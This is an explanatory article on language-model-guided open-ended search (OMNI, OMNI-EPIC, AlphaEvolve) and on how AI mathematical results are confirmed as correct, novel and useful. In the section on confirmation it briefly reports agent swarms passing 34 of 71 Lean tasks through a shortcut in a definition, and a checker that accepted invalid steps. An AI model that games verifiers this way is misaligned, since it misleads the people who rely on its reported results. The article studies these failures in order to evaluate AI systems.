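# Confirmed results from open-ended search guided by a model's judgment

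## How a search decides what to keep

Open-ended search is a family of computer methods that keep producing new items, such as programs, robot behaviors or research ideas, without a fixed end goal. The search builds each new item from items it has already stored, so early decisions about what to keep affect what it produces later. The term became common in the study of artificial life, and the usual models for such a search are biological evolution and human technology, which keep producing new things without a final goal.

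Since about 2023, some researchers have used a language model to decide what a search keeps. They ask the model which items are interesting, new or promising, and the search builds on its answers. Outsiders have since tested some of what these systems produced. The successes don't show that the model's judgment helped, because another way of choosing might have kept the same items.

### The loop and the selection signal

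Nearly all of these systems run the same loop. A program generates a candidate, usually by altering an earlier item, evaluates it, and then keeps or discards it. Kept candidates go into an archive, from which the program picks a parent for the next candidate.

Systems differ mainly in their selection signal, which determines which candidates the search keeps and builds on. The signal can be a score, a measure of difference, a model's judgment or a person's choice. On the website Picbreeder, for example, visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. Woolley and Stanley cite it in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* as an experiment with no explicit objective set in advance.

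A maze experiment shows how much the signal matters. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) searched for control programs that could steer a simulated robot through mazes with dead ends. The robot senses its surroundings but never sees the whole maze, and the search evaluates each candidate program by the robot's position when time runs out. Suppose robot A stops two metres from the exit, in a dead end with a solid wall in the way. Robot B stops nine metres from the exit, in a corridor that leads to it.

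An exact scorer is a program that returns the same correct verdict on a candidate every time. In the maze, the obvious one measures straight-line distance to the exit. It gives A a 2 and B a 9, so the search keeps A and goes on breeding robots that press against the same wall. Both scores are correct, but straight-line distance is a poor guide to progress here because it ignores walls, as *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) notes. Researchers call such an objective deceptive. According to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), it eliminates the intermediate robots that a successful search would have needed. This problem does not arise when improving the score leads toward the desired result. AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for evolving programs, relies on scores of that sort.

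Novelty search, the method that Lehman and Stanley proposed, drops the exit from the calculation. It scores a robot by how far its stopping point lies from the stopping points already seen:

novelty(x) = [d(x, y₁) + d(x, y₂) + … + d(x, yₖ)] / k

Here d is distance, and y₁ to yₖ are the k stopping points nearest to x, among the current batch of robots and the archive. The original maze work used k = 15, but this example uses k = 3 for simplicity. If earlier robots stopped 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 metres from A, its novelty is 0.4. If B's nearest neighbours are 5, 6 and 7 metres away, its novelty is 6, and the search keeps B. Once many robots have reached B's corridor, scores there fall and the search moves on, perhaps round the corner to the exit.

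Novelty search is an ordinary evolutionary algorithm except that it scores candidates by novelty instead of fitness, as *Solution and Fitness Evolution (SAFE)* (2022) points out. In the original version, a stopping point entered the archive when its novelty passed a threshold that the program adjusted during the run. *SAFE* instead used an archive of fixed size, in which a sufficiently novel newcomer replaced the least novel entry. In Lehman and Stanley's experiments, novelty search did significantly better than search by objective at solving the mazes and at getting a simulated two-legged robot to walk.

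Somebody still has to define d, which is easy for stopping points in a maze but not for research ideas. Novelty search will also keep a robot that stops in a pointless corner, as long as the corner is unvisited and far from the others. The search runs out of pointless corners fairly soon in a walled maze, but it does not soon run out of pointless candidates in a space of all possible programs or experiments.

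A program could use a language model instead of the formula, describing A, B and the stored runs in words and asking which new run is worth building on. The model might pick B because the robot found a way round a wall, and pass over a run in which the robot only wandered into an empty corner. Nobody has to define "worth building on", but the result is a judgment that no calculation can check and that another model or a different wording of the question might reverse.

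*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives the best-known formal definition of open-endedness, which uses none of these signals. It defines open-endedness by how well an observer can predict a system's output. The system produces items X₁, X₂ and so on, and an observer who has seen the first t items predicts a later item X_T with error ℓ(t, T). The output is novel if, for an observer who stops learning at time t, every later item is eventually followed by one that is harder to predict: for every T > t there is a T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)], where E is the average over chance. The output is learnable if seeing more items always makes prediction better: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. An open-ended system has both properties. A television showing random static isn't novel once the observer has learned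 the statistics of the static. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated random channels isn't learnable, because the channels already seen don't help the observer predict the next. Interestingness enters the definition only through ℓ, which reflects the observer's choice of which features are worth predicting. By this definition AlphaGo, the Go program, is open-ended for human observers, although it trains to win a game with fixed rules. The definition doesn't require any item to be true or useful.

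### Why researchers wanted a judge

The need for a judge arose in work on training agents, which are programs that learn to act by trial and error. An agent needs a supply of tasks to keep learning, and a rich enough simulated world has infinitely many. One established way to filter them is by learning progress. The training program tracks the agent's success rate on each task and favours tasks where the rate is changing. This removes tasks the agent has mastered and tasks that are far too hard for it.

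Selecting tasks by learning progress does not remove enough of them. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues argued in *OMNI* (2023) that countless learnable tasks remain that nobody would want an agent to learn, most of them small variations on tasks it has already met. One example from the literature is kicking a ball into a goal from a slightly different spot. An agent may make real learning progress on every such variation, so it can spend its whole training on them.

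Researchers had tried to write formulas for interestingness, but searches that optimized for them went wrong. For instance, a formula that rewards whatever the agent cannot predict will reward random static forever. *OMNI* treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It proposes using a language model's judgment instead. People write a great deal about what they find interesting or dull, so a model trained on that writing should have picked up a working sense of the difference, even though nobody can state it as an equation. Hughes and colleagues similarly argue for building a "proxy observer" into the system to steer it toward what a human observer would find new and learnable. They warn that without such steering, a search across all of mathematics or all proteins may end up producing obscure theorems and useless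 molecules.

### OMNI: a model picks the next task

*OMNI* adds a language model as a judge to an existing training loop. The agent practises tasks, and the program records its success rate on each. The program uses changes in those rates to work out which tasks the agent can currently learn. The language model then receives descriptions in words of the tasks the agent already does well and of the candidate tasks, and sorts the candidates into interesting and boring. The program samples the next practice tasks mostly from those that are both learnable and interesting. As the agent improves, the list of tasks it does well changes, and so do the model's answers.

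Zhang and colleagues tested this in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft; in BabyAI, a grid world where the agent follows written instructions; and in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household rooms. Agents trained with the judge learned more than agents whose tasks were picked at random or by learning progress alone.

The test's design limits what we can conclude from it. The researchers made the boring tasks themselves, by padding the task lists with variations, and measured how well the agent did when a judge steered it past them. They could even build an oracle by hand, a judge that already knew which tasks were padding. This is a sensible way to check whether a model can recognize triviality, but in a real search for discoveries, nobody knows in advance which tasks are trivial.

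A comparison in the paper's appendix bears on whether the search needs a judge at all. Zhang and colleagues compared the language model with a formula in the spirit of novelty search. The formula turned each task description into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together, and measured the distances between them. It did as well as the judge on tasks that only repeated an earlier task a different number of times, but the judge did better on compound tasks, which string simpler ones together. The judge's advantage appeared where telling a new task from a trivial one took some understanding of what the task involved. The judge also made mistakes over synonyms, where two descriptions differ in wording but hardly in substance.

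### OMNI-EPIC: a model also writes the task

*OMNI* could only choose among tasks that its simulated worlds allowed. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed much of that limit by having language models write the code for each task, including the simulated scene and the rule for rewarding the agent. The agent was a small wheeled robot, modelled on R2-D2, with six possible actions.

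1. The program picks a task at random from the archive and retrieves the stored tasks most similar to it, five that the agent learned and five that it failed.
2. A language model reads these examples and describes a new task in words. Its instructions ask for something the robot can learn and that is also interesting.
3. A model turns the description into Python code for a physics simulator. If the code fails to run, the error message goes back to the model, for at most five rounds.
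4. A judge, here the model GPT-4o, compares the new task with the ten most similar tasks in the archive and answers yes or no to whether it is interesting. The program discards the task on a no.
5. The agent trains on the task, starting from the skills it learned on the closest earlier task.
6. A success check, also code that a model wrote, decides whether the agent has managed the task. Successes go into the archive. A failed task goes back for one revision, and if the agent fails again the program stores it as a failure, so that later proposals can take account of it.

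The archive begins with three simple task descriptions. In a run of 200 rounds, the system went on to generate tasks with moving platforms, levers, ball games against an opponent, and the cleanup of a building site while a bulldozer drove around. To save computing time, Faldor and colleagues trained no robot in that run and assumed the agent would succeed at every task. The run therefore shows that the system can produce varied tasks, but not that a robot can learn them. They also did five shorter runs with real training. In the one they describe most fully, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and the judge rejected one task.

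The judge rejected only one task. Its instructions counted a task as interesting if it met any one of several conditions, including being new, surprising, useful to people or fun to watch. If the judgment of interestingness mattered in that run, it mattered mostly at the second step, where the instructions shaped what the model proposed.

Faldor and colleagues compared the full system with a version that had no archive and a version that dropped both the request for interesting tasks and the later check for interestingness. Because the second version dropped both, the comparison cannot separate their effects. One measure was variety, which the researchers calculated by turning every task into an embedding, flattening the embeddings onto a two-dimensional grid and counting the cells each version filled. In the long runs, the full system filled significantly more cells than either of the others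 (p < 0.05). This p-value deserves little weight because there were only three runs of each version. With three runs against three, the exact form of the test they used cannot give a p-value below 0.05, even if every run of one version beats every run of the other. In the shorter runs with real training, the differences were in the same direction but not always significant.

The other measure counted tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard, that the agent went on to solve, and that a language model judged interesting given the tasks solved before. The full system again scored highest, over five runs of each version. Using a model's judgment of what is interesting both to select tasks and to grade the result is circular. Faldor and colleagues partly address this in an appendix, where the full system also scored highest on an older version of the measure that leaves out interestingness.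 But that version still depends on the success check, and when 50 people watched videos of the robot, their verdicts agreed with the check 72.7% of the time.

Another experiment kept the instruction to propose interesting and novel tasks but removed all mention of what the robot could learn. The robot learned none of the resulting tasks. The choice of examples also mattered. When the program drew them at random from the archive instead of using the most similar tasks, the run ended with 5 learned tasks.

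For both systems, the researchers measured benefits only in simulated worlds and task collections they had set up. Nobody outside had a use for the finished tasks or tested them against a need of their own. Faldor and colleagues searched online and found no environments matching theirs, but they acknowledged that the models might have seen similar ones in training. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, a later paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that earlier methods of writing environments with models often produced isolated behaviors rather than a sustained sequence in which each skill prepares the agent for the next.

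### How well a model's taste matches people's

Both systems assume that language models and people find similar things interesting. Neither the archive nor the training loop tests this, though other work has begun to. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) compared ratings of mathematics problems by models and by people recruited online. Depending on the model, its average ratings accounted for between about 48% and 78% of the variation in the average human ratings. The spread of ratings also differed, and only one model, the small Mistral 7B Instruct, came near the human range of opinion on each problem. Among the models built for step-by-step reasoning, ratings of interest and difficulty correlated at 0.9 or higher, so the problems they rated as harder were generally the ones they rated as more interesting. Those models are at least a year old, and current ones may do better or worse.

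*What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) observes that exploring agents have generally relied on a model's judgment of interestingness without comparing it with what people select. It compared a model judge and features that a program can compute with mathematicians' selections, and found that the two complemented each other, which suggests that each captures something the other misses. This fits the *OMNI* appendix, where the formula performed comparably on one kind of task and worse on another.

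A more basic objection is that matching human taste may be the wrong aim. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) grants that the approach has worked in practice, but points out that what helps a person learn may not help an artificial learner. A judge trained on human writing may also overlook promising directions in areas where people have no intuitions yet. The objection is strongest when the purpose is to train an agent. If the goal is a theorem or a drug for people to use, human interest is at least part of what makes the result valuable.

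## What counts as a judgment-driven search and as a confirmed result

People call two different kinds of system open-ended or autonomous. One kind invents its own problems but grades every answer by running code. The other uses a language model to rank answers to a problem that a scientist set. Using the same labels for both confuses who chose the goal with what selected among the candidates. Anyone counting results has to keep these apart and also needs a rule for what confirms a result.

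### Who chose the goal, and what selected the candidates

In AlphaEvolve, people choose the goal, formulate the problem and supply the program that scores the answers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes systems of this kind as ones in which the model proposes answers and a program scores them.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) keeps the exact scorer but lets the system choose its own goals. A single language model invents coding tasks, tries to solve them, and learns from the results. In one kind of task, the model gets a short program and an input and must work out the output. Running the program gives the right answer, so grading requires no opinion. The model earns rewards both for correct solutions and for the quality of the tasks it proposes, as *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains.

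*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system for generating scientific hypotheses. A scientist writes the research goal in ordinary language, and a model compares and ranks the hypotheses in a tournament. In *OMNI*, by contrast, the system picks its own next task, and a model judges which tasks are interesting.

| | An exact scorer selects | A model judge selects |
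|---|---|---|
| A person chose the goal | AlphaEvolve | Co-Scientist |
| The system chose the goal | Absolute Zero | *OMNI* |

The right-hand column lists the judgment-driven searches. The question given to the judge can be quite crude. *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures by Encoding How Theorems Build* (2026) has a model score a conjecture's interest from 1 to 3, where 1 means that few people would care. The judge's influence can still be large. *OMNI* multiplies the sampling weight of a task judged boring by 0.001, which almost removes the task from training.

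Co-Scientist is only partly open-ended, because the scientist's goal limits what it looks for and scientists can add their own ideas during the search. It still counts as a judgment-driven search because most of the ranking comes from the model's comparisons. If one of its hypotheses holds up, that is evidence about how well a model picks answers, but not about whether a model can pick worthwhile goals.

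*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. The system comes from the same research tradition as *OMNI* and keeps a similarly open archive, but it chooses parents by their score on a coding benchmark, with a preference for those that have few offspring. A language model generates candidates by deciding what to change in the parent, but it does not select among them, so the search is score-driven rather than judgment-driven.

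*AutoDiscovery* (2025) counts as a judgment-driven search, even though it follows a computed score. A model proposes hypotheses about a dataset, and ordinary data analysis tests whether each one holds. The program steers the search by how far each result shifts the model's own belief, which it estimates by asking the model repeatedly, before and after the analysis, whether the hypothesis is true.

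Most of the famous AI results in mathematics from 2026 also belong on the left. In August, for example, an Anthropic employee asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that the model produced more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty subagents. It must have judged which ideas were promising, but it pursued them to make progress on a conjecture that a person had chosen, and a proof checker verified the resulting theorem. *What makes a theorem interesting?* also describes the year's contributions as the pursuit of a fixed objective within a relatively fixed set of concepts.

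### What each kind of confirmation can show

External confirmation comes from people or tests that took no part in selecting the result. Another language model's judgment is weak evidence, because models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a panel of nine model judges whose votes were equivalent to about two independent votes.

A machine-checked proof gives the greatest certainty. In a language such as Lean, a small program checks every step, so a reader need not trust whoever wrote the proof. The checker cannot establish that the formal statement means what its writers intended. In one formalization from the physics of gases, Lean accepted a statement that held only because a class of functions in it contained only the zero function, and a human reviewer caught the problem. Gusev and Bernal Neira also report a 2026 research swarm in which 34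 of 71 Lean tasks passed by using a shortcut in a definition. Somebody therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

Exact tests can similarly confirm objects and programs. A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. In August 2026, three researchers working with Claude announced one with 668 rows, the smallest size for which nobody had found an example. A computer can check it by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. The checking program can itself have errors, though. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents first reported certified bounds for 269 of 289 optimization problems, then found that their checker had accepted invalid steps. After the repair, a new run certified bounds for 203.

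Independent replication guards against flukes and against mistakes peculiar to one team or one piece of code. It is stronger evidence when the second team uses a different method. In its August run, Claude proved that more than 66% of the zeros covered by the Riemann hypothesis lie where the hypothesis places them, compared with the previously proven figure of about 42%. A separate proof by a different method later reached the same figure. In other fields, results fail to replicate often enough that checking them is worthwhile. Large projects reproduced 36% of the results they tested in psychology and 61% in experimental economics. A successful replication can still repeat a wrong interpretation of the data, and it doesn't show whether the finding was new.

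Many claims about cells, drugs or materials can only be tested in laboratory experiments. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrast these experiments with checks in mathematics and program search, which cost almost nothing. A laboratory test is slow and expensive, and it provides only partial evidence. For example, a drug that kills leukaemia cells in a dish, as some of Co-Scientist's suggestions did, may not help a patient. Because tests are expensive, scientists usually run only a few, on candidates they have already screened, so the success rate reflects their choices as well as the model's.

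In a blind expert rating, specialists score ideas without knowing which came from a machine. This removes one source of bias and lets researchers compare systems on the same problems. But the ratings measure how good an idea looks, and a hypothesis can score well and still be false.

Peer review looks at a whole piece of work, including its argument and its relation to earlier research, but it catches fewer errors than people tend to assume. In controlled trials, reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors and weaknesses that researchers had planted in manuscripts, and training helped little. Reviewers of the same manuscript also agree only weakly. Checking by named experts who set out to verify one result is much stronger. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances in the plane in May 2026, nine outside mathematicians published a paper that verified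 and explained the argument. One of them, Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation (*Automation Without Understanding*, 2026).

The most direct evidence that a result is worth having is that others use it. That use can take years to appear, and it depends partly on visibility, since people cite a well-known author's theorem more often than an equally interesting one by someone obscure. *Mapping Mathematical Hardness* (2026) describes a test for machine-assisted discoveries proposed by the number theorist Bryan Birch. One of its conditions is that the discovery should be important enough to spark new research, which nobody can check on the day it is announced.

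### True, new and useful

None of these forms of confirmation establishes everything people mean by "discovery", which is that a result is true, new to the world and useful. A result can have any one of these qualities without the others.

Two AI efforts found the same simple, correct counterexample to Erdős problem 397, but the result was neither new nor needed for other research. The problem turned out to be a variant of one that China had set in 2012 to select its team for the mathematical olympiad.

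The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October 2026, days after releasing a batch of 722, are an example of novelty without a valid proof. Their claims were new as far as anyone has reported, but the proofs contained a sign error, so nobody can build on them.

A result can be in wide use for years without being established. The generalized quantum Stein's lemma, from quantum information theory, appeared in 2010 and was widely used until someone found a gap in its proof thirteen years later. Researchers have since supplied a new proof and checked it in Lean.

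*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026), by Feng, Trinh and colleagues, is the clearest example of how much these distinctions affect a count. They ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini, on 700 questions by Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. Aletheia's own verifier passed 212 answers as potentially correct. Human graders reached a definite verdict on 200 of these and found 63 technically correct, but 50 of the 63 answered an interpretation of the question that Erdős did not intend, often a trivial one. Literature searches found earlier solutions to 8 of the other 13, leaving 5. Of the 200 graded answers, 31.5% count if an answer only has to be correct, 6.5% if it must also address the intended question, and 2.5% if it must also be new.

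Feng and colleagues found the last step the hardest. The final searches reduced their count of new solutions from nine to five, and their experts thought that none of the five amounted to a research paper on its own. The researchers add that formal verification would not have helped with any of these difficulties.

Novelty is hard to establish because it depends on a search that finds nothing. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) explains why a program can't establish that a theorem is new by checking whether it is in Mathlib, the main library of Lean theorems. A theorem may be missing because it is too trivial for anyone to have added, or because its proof appeared only in an ordinary paper. Even a careful search covers only the literature the searcher can reach. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) tallies a public register of AI work on Erdős problems through June 2026. Among entries where people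 played no significant part and knew of no comparable work beforehand, somebody later found comparable work for about three in ten.

The best available way to check that a result is new is a determined search for earlier solutions by someone with no stake in it. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that after an AI system solved the problem, a forum participant who had often found earlier solutions to supposedly new results looked for one and found none. A solution that passes this test isn't necessarily original in every sense. One of Feng's co-authors, who was partly responsible for the result, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work.

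A result can also be new to the system but already known to people. Aletheia's logs contained no sign that it had copied the solutions it rediscovered, but it may have absorbed them in training. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) suggests a cleaner experiment, which is training a model only on mathematics up to a certain date and then comparing its discoveries with those people made. Co-Scientist had a similar test when researchers asked it about a question in bacterial genetics that they had already answered but not published, and it proposed the mechanism they had found. This is good evidence of ability, but the researchers had made the discovery first.

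### Can interestingness be defined?

Truth and novelty have imperfect tests, but interestingness has none. If it did, a program could compute it and a search would not need a judge. Simple formulas for interestingness fail on familiar cases. One popular measure divides the length of a proof by the length of the statement, on the assumption that a short claim with a long proof must be deep. A routine calculation can score high on this measure, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes scores low because it takes only a few lines.

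*What makes a theorem interesting?*, from November 2026, makes interestingness relative to whoever is judging. It describes each theorem x by a list of measurements φ(x), such as the length of its statement, the size of its proof and how long a chain of earlier results it rests on. A community c then values the theorem at

I_c(x) = w_c · φ(x)

where w_c holds one weight for each measurement, saying how much that community cares about it. Nobody can observe the weights directly, so the paper estimates them from what mathematicians single out: theorems that Mathlib's contributors mark as main results, theorems on curated lists, and theorems with names.

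The test measures how often the formula ranks a theorem that mathematicians singled out above one from the same field that they did not. Guessing would score 50%. The formula scored 78% for main results and 83% for both listed and named theorems. A language model given only the statements scored 76% for main results, 81% for listed theorems and 77% for named ones. Combining the two raised the scores to 81%, 87% and 84%. When the model was also given the proofs, it matched the formula on main results and named theorems and beat it on listed ones, apparently because it has learned which theorems people teach and survey. The model was a fairly small one from 2024, so a current one might do better. No single measurement did as well as the full set, and adding how often later proofs used a theorem made almost no difference.

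The groups also agreed with one another more than one might expect. The paper replaces a group's own weights with average weights and asks how much of its advantage over guessing remains. For main results, the average weights scored 0.758 and the group's own weights 0.783, so the share that remains is

(0.758 − 0.5) / (0.783 − 0.5) ≈ 91%

It is 99% for lists and 98% for names. Mathematicians in different fields showed no separate tastes, although individual authors had small, stable ones. This agreement may reflect the education and canon that all of these groups share more than it reflects the theorems.

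The formula is weakest at the tasks for which an open-ended search would most need it. Such a search has to choose among close variants of an idea, and it may also have to invent new concepts. The paper tested the first task by grouping real theorems with dull variants written by a language model and removing clues from the surrounding text. The formula ranked the real theorem first in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for guessing. On definitions, the formula scored 61% and the language model 55%, while a measure of later use scored 68%. Mathematicians seem to value a definition for what it makes possible, which nobody can measure when it first appears.

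A program can also search for the measure of interestingness itself. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) uses a language model to drive a method that writes these measures, which led to better discovery of concepts in elementary number theory and finite fields than measures written by hand. The paper still counted producing concepts as success, whether or not mathematicians wanted them.

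Interestingness can therefore be defined well enough to predict much of what a particular community will single out, but a high score from a formula or a model does not confirm a discovery. It is a reason to check whether the result is true, new or useful.

### Too strict, or too lenient?

One objection to rules like these is that they are unfair to new systems. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that critics demand a breakthrough, then demand more whenever a system achieves one, although most science consists of small, sound steps. Checking is also slow. They gave swarms of agents little more than a topic or a field, and within weeks had material for 45 papers and 8 experimental programs. One person would need more than seven months to review it all, at three working days per paper or program. Much of what such systems produce is unconfirmed simply because nobody has had time to check it.

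Unchecked results belong in a separate category from failed ones, and small results should count. A modest lemma is a confirmed result if an outsider has verified it, while a grand theory that nobody has examined is not confirmed yet. Failures should be dated, because each one describes a single model at a particular time.

Any rule for what counts as confirmed will favor exactly scored searches, because they come with an easy test that outsiders can often run themselves. People use a model as the judge mostly where no such test exists, so confirming those results takes more work and time. A shorter list of confirmed results from judgment-driven searches could therefore reflect the difficulty of checking as much as the quality of the ideas.

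The opposite complaint is that peer review lets too much through, and the trials with planted errors support it. Disregarding peer review entirely would be too strict, since that would also disqualify much of human science. But an accepted paper should carry less weight than a proof or a replication, and should be reported with its venue and how selective that venue was.

### Four questions for each case

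The same four questions apply to every system and every result. Aletheia's solution to Erdős problem 1051, which Feng and colleagues consider the most substantial of their five solutions, provides one example of possible answers.

1. What selected it? People chose the collection of problems. A model's verifier then passed the answer as potentially correct, and human graders kept it. The verifier assessed correctness, not interest, so this is not a case of a model's taste at work.

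2. Who confirmed it? Mathematicians on the project checked the proof, and the team also circulated its solutions among outside experts. That is stronger than a model's review and weaker than a check by people with no connection to the project.

3. Was it new to the world? Earlier papers had treated closely related problems, but the team found none that fully solved this one. They call their classification an upper bound on novelty, because somebody may yet find an earlier solution.

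4. Did the judgment matter? The verifier spared people from reading 488 other answers. To know whether it chose well, one would need the share of good answers among those 488, or among a random sample of all 700, to set beside the 13 in 200 that it delivered.

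## What exactly scored search has produced

Outsiders have had more than a year to check, rework and beat the results of AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Its predecessor, FunSearch, is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023 Romera-Paredes and colleagues used FunSearch to look for cap sets, which are sets of points, no three on a line, in a grid with three positions along each axis. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points until FunSearch produced a program that builds one with 512. Google DeepMind (2025) says this work was the first to show that language models can write functions that help discover new and provably correct knowledge on an open problem. FunSearch changed one function of 10 to 20 lines at a time and used millions of samples from small models. AlphaEvolve rewrites whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands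 of samples from stronger models.

### How AlphaEvolve works

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that a user sets up and then leaves running.

1. The user writes a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and supplies an evaluator, which is a function that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. The starting program can be very crude.
2. The system draws a parent from its database of earlier programs, along with several others as inspiration. It puts their code and scores into a prompt, with any equations, papers or advice from the user.
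3. A language model proposes edits to the parent, each consisting of a passage of existing code and its replacement. The original system used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for quantity and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ideas.
4. The evaluator runs the new program. It can start with easy tests and save the expensive ones for programs that pass.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores. High scorers are more likely to become parents, but the database also keeps different kinds of program and several separate populations, so that one early success doesn't crowd out everything else.

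The language model's judgment has little effect on which suggestions survive. A bad suggestion uses some computing time and then drops out with a low score, so the search can run for many steps without building on false claims. AlphaEvolve can optionally use a language model to grade qualities that are hard to measure in code, such as a program's simplicity, and add the grade to the scores. For mathematical problems, though, the evaluator is typically a short piece of ordinary code.

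For many problems, AlphaEvolve evolves a program that searches for the answer, rather than the answer itself. It gives each program the best answer so far and a fixed time to run (1,000 seconds, for example), then scores the program by how much it improves on that answer. One slow call to a language model can then start a fast search through millions of candidates.

Novikov and colleagues also tested how much the database contributed by running a version that gave the model the same starting program every time, so it could never build on earlier successes. This version did clearly worse over three runs on both problems they tried, matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. The gains therefore came partly from building on earlier programs, not only from the quality of the model's suggestions.

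### Multiplying matrices

The standard way to multiply two 2×2 matrices takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way that takes seven. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve produced a method for 4×4 matrices of complex numbers that takes 48.

The saving grows with the size of the matrices, because the entries of the 4×4 matrix can themselves be blocks. When n is a power of 4, multiplying two n×n matrices takes

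48^(log₄ n) = n^(log₄ 48) ≈ n^2.792

multiplications, compared with about n^2.807 for Strassen's method. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, that is about 12% fewer.

To find its 48-multiplication method for 4×4 matrices, AlphaEvolve started from a standard numerical optimizer and made 15 successive changes to it. It scored each version by the fewest multiplications that version reached and by how many of its random starts reached that number. The evaluator rounded the method's coefficients to whole or half numbers, so anyone can check the result exactly by expanding the 48 products and confirming that they combine into the right 16 entries. The same approach improved the records for 14 sizes of matrix product, but for two 3×3 matrices it only matched the known 23 multiplications.

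Outsiders soon improved the 48-step method. *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) removed the need for complex numbers. Certain changes of coordinates turn one valid method into another with the same number of multiplications, and the three researchers found a change that left only fractions. Their version works in any number system that allows division by 2. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026), they found a variant with smaller rounding errors, which they call the most accurate known method that needs fewer than the ordinary n³ steps.

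Igor Kaporin announced a similar result in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve. Unlike AlphaEvolve's method, Kaporin's requires complex numbers, as later work showed. Still, Novikov and colleagues' claim that theirs was the first improvement in 56 years now looks too strong. An earlier DeepMind system had reached 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0.

### The kissing number in 11 dimensions

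The kissing number is the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 for circles in the plane and 12 for spheres in three dimensions. In most higher dimensions nobody knows it, and progress usually means finding an arrangement with more spheres than the best one known.

AlphaEvolve's evaluator placed spheres of radius 1 around the central one, with their centers at distance 2 from its center. It then added up the overlaps:

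loss = sum over all pairs of max(0, 2 − d)

where d is the distance between the centers of two outer spheres. A loss of zero means that the arrangement is valid. Computers round numbers, so in practice the researchers accepted a loss below about 10⁻²⁰, which is small enough for a short mathematical argument to turn the arrangement into an exact one. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve raised the record from 592 spheres to 593.

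The 592 bound was a recent result from Mikhail Ganzhinov, a doctoral candidate at Aalto University in Finland, who also set records of 510 in dimension 10 and 1,932 in dimension 14. HIIT's *Researcher cracks new 'kissing number' bounds* reports that AlphaEvolve overtook him only in dimension 11, by one.

AlphaEvolve's record lasted less than a year. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (2026) describes EinsteinArena, a platform where AI agents post solutions to open problems and comment on each other's. Agents there reached 594, and further work building on that solution raised the record to 604 by April 11, 2026. According to Together AI, which helped build the platform, one agent supplied the main construction and several others finished it. The others first used a least-squares method to shrink the remaining overlap from 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻⁵⁰, then replaced coordinates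 such as 1.9999… with 2, which made the arrangement exact.

*Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (2026) reports that another multi-agent system later produced exact arrangements of 604 spheres in dimension 11, and adds its own records in nineteen dimensions. The best proven upper limit in dimension 11 is 868, so 604 may be far from the true answer. The record in dimension 12 is still 840. *GigaEvo* (2025) describes an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve that reached 840 easily but could not exceed it, and *Structure of kissing arrangements in ℝ¹²* (2026) calls that dimension a remarkable exception to recent progress.

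### Dozens of problems with mathematicians

Novikov and colleagues first tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and a colleague, 2025) reported on 67 problems, including those where the system fell short. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them and improved on it in several. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average.

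| Problem | Best before | With AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications for two 4×4 complex matrices | 49 | 48 |
| Multiplications for a 3×4 by a 4×7 matrix | 66 | 63 |
| Spheres touching a central sphere in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| An autocorrelation constant, upper bound | 1.50992 | 1.5032 |
| The difference-basis constant, upper bound | 2.6571 | 2.6390 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap constant, upper bound | 0.380927 | 0.380924 |

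Lower is better in every row except the spheres, where higher is better. The evidence for each improvement is a specific object, such as a list of numbers or a function with many steps, that anyone can download and test.

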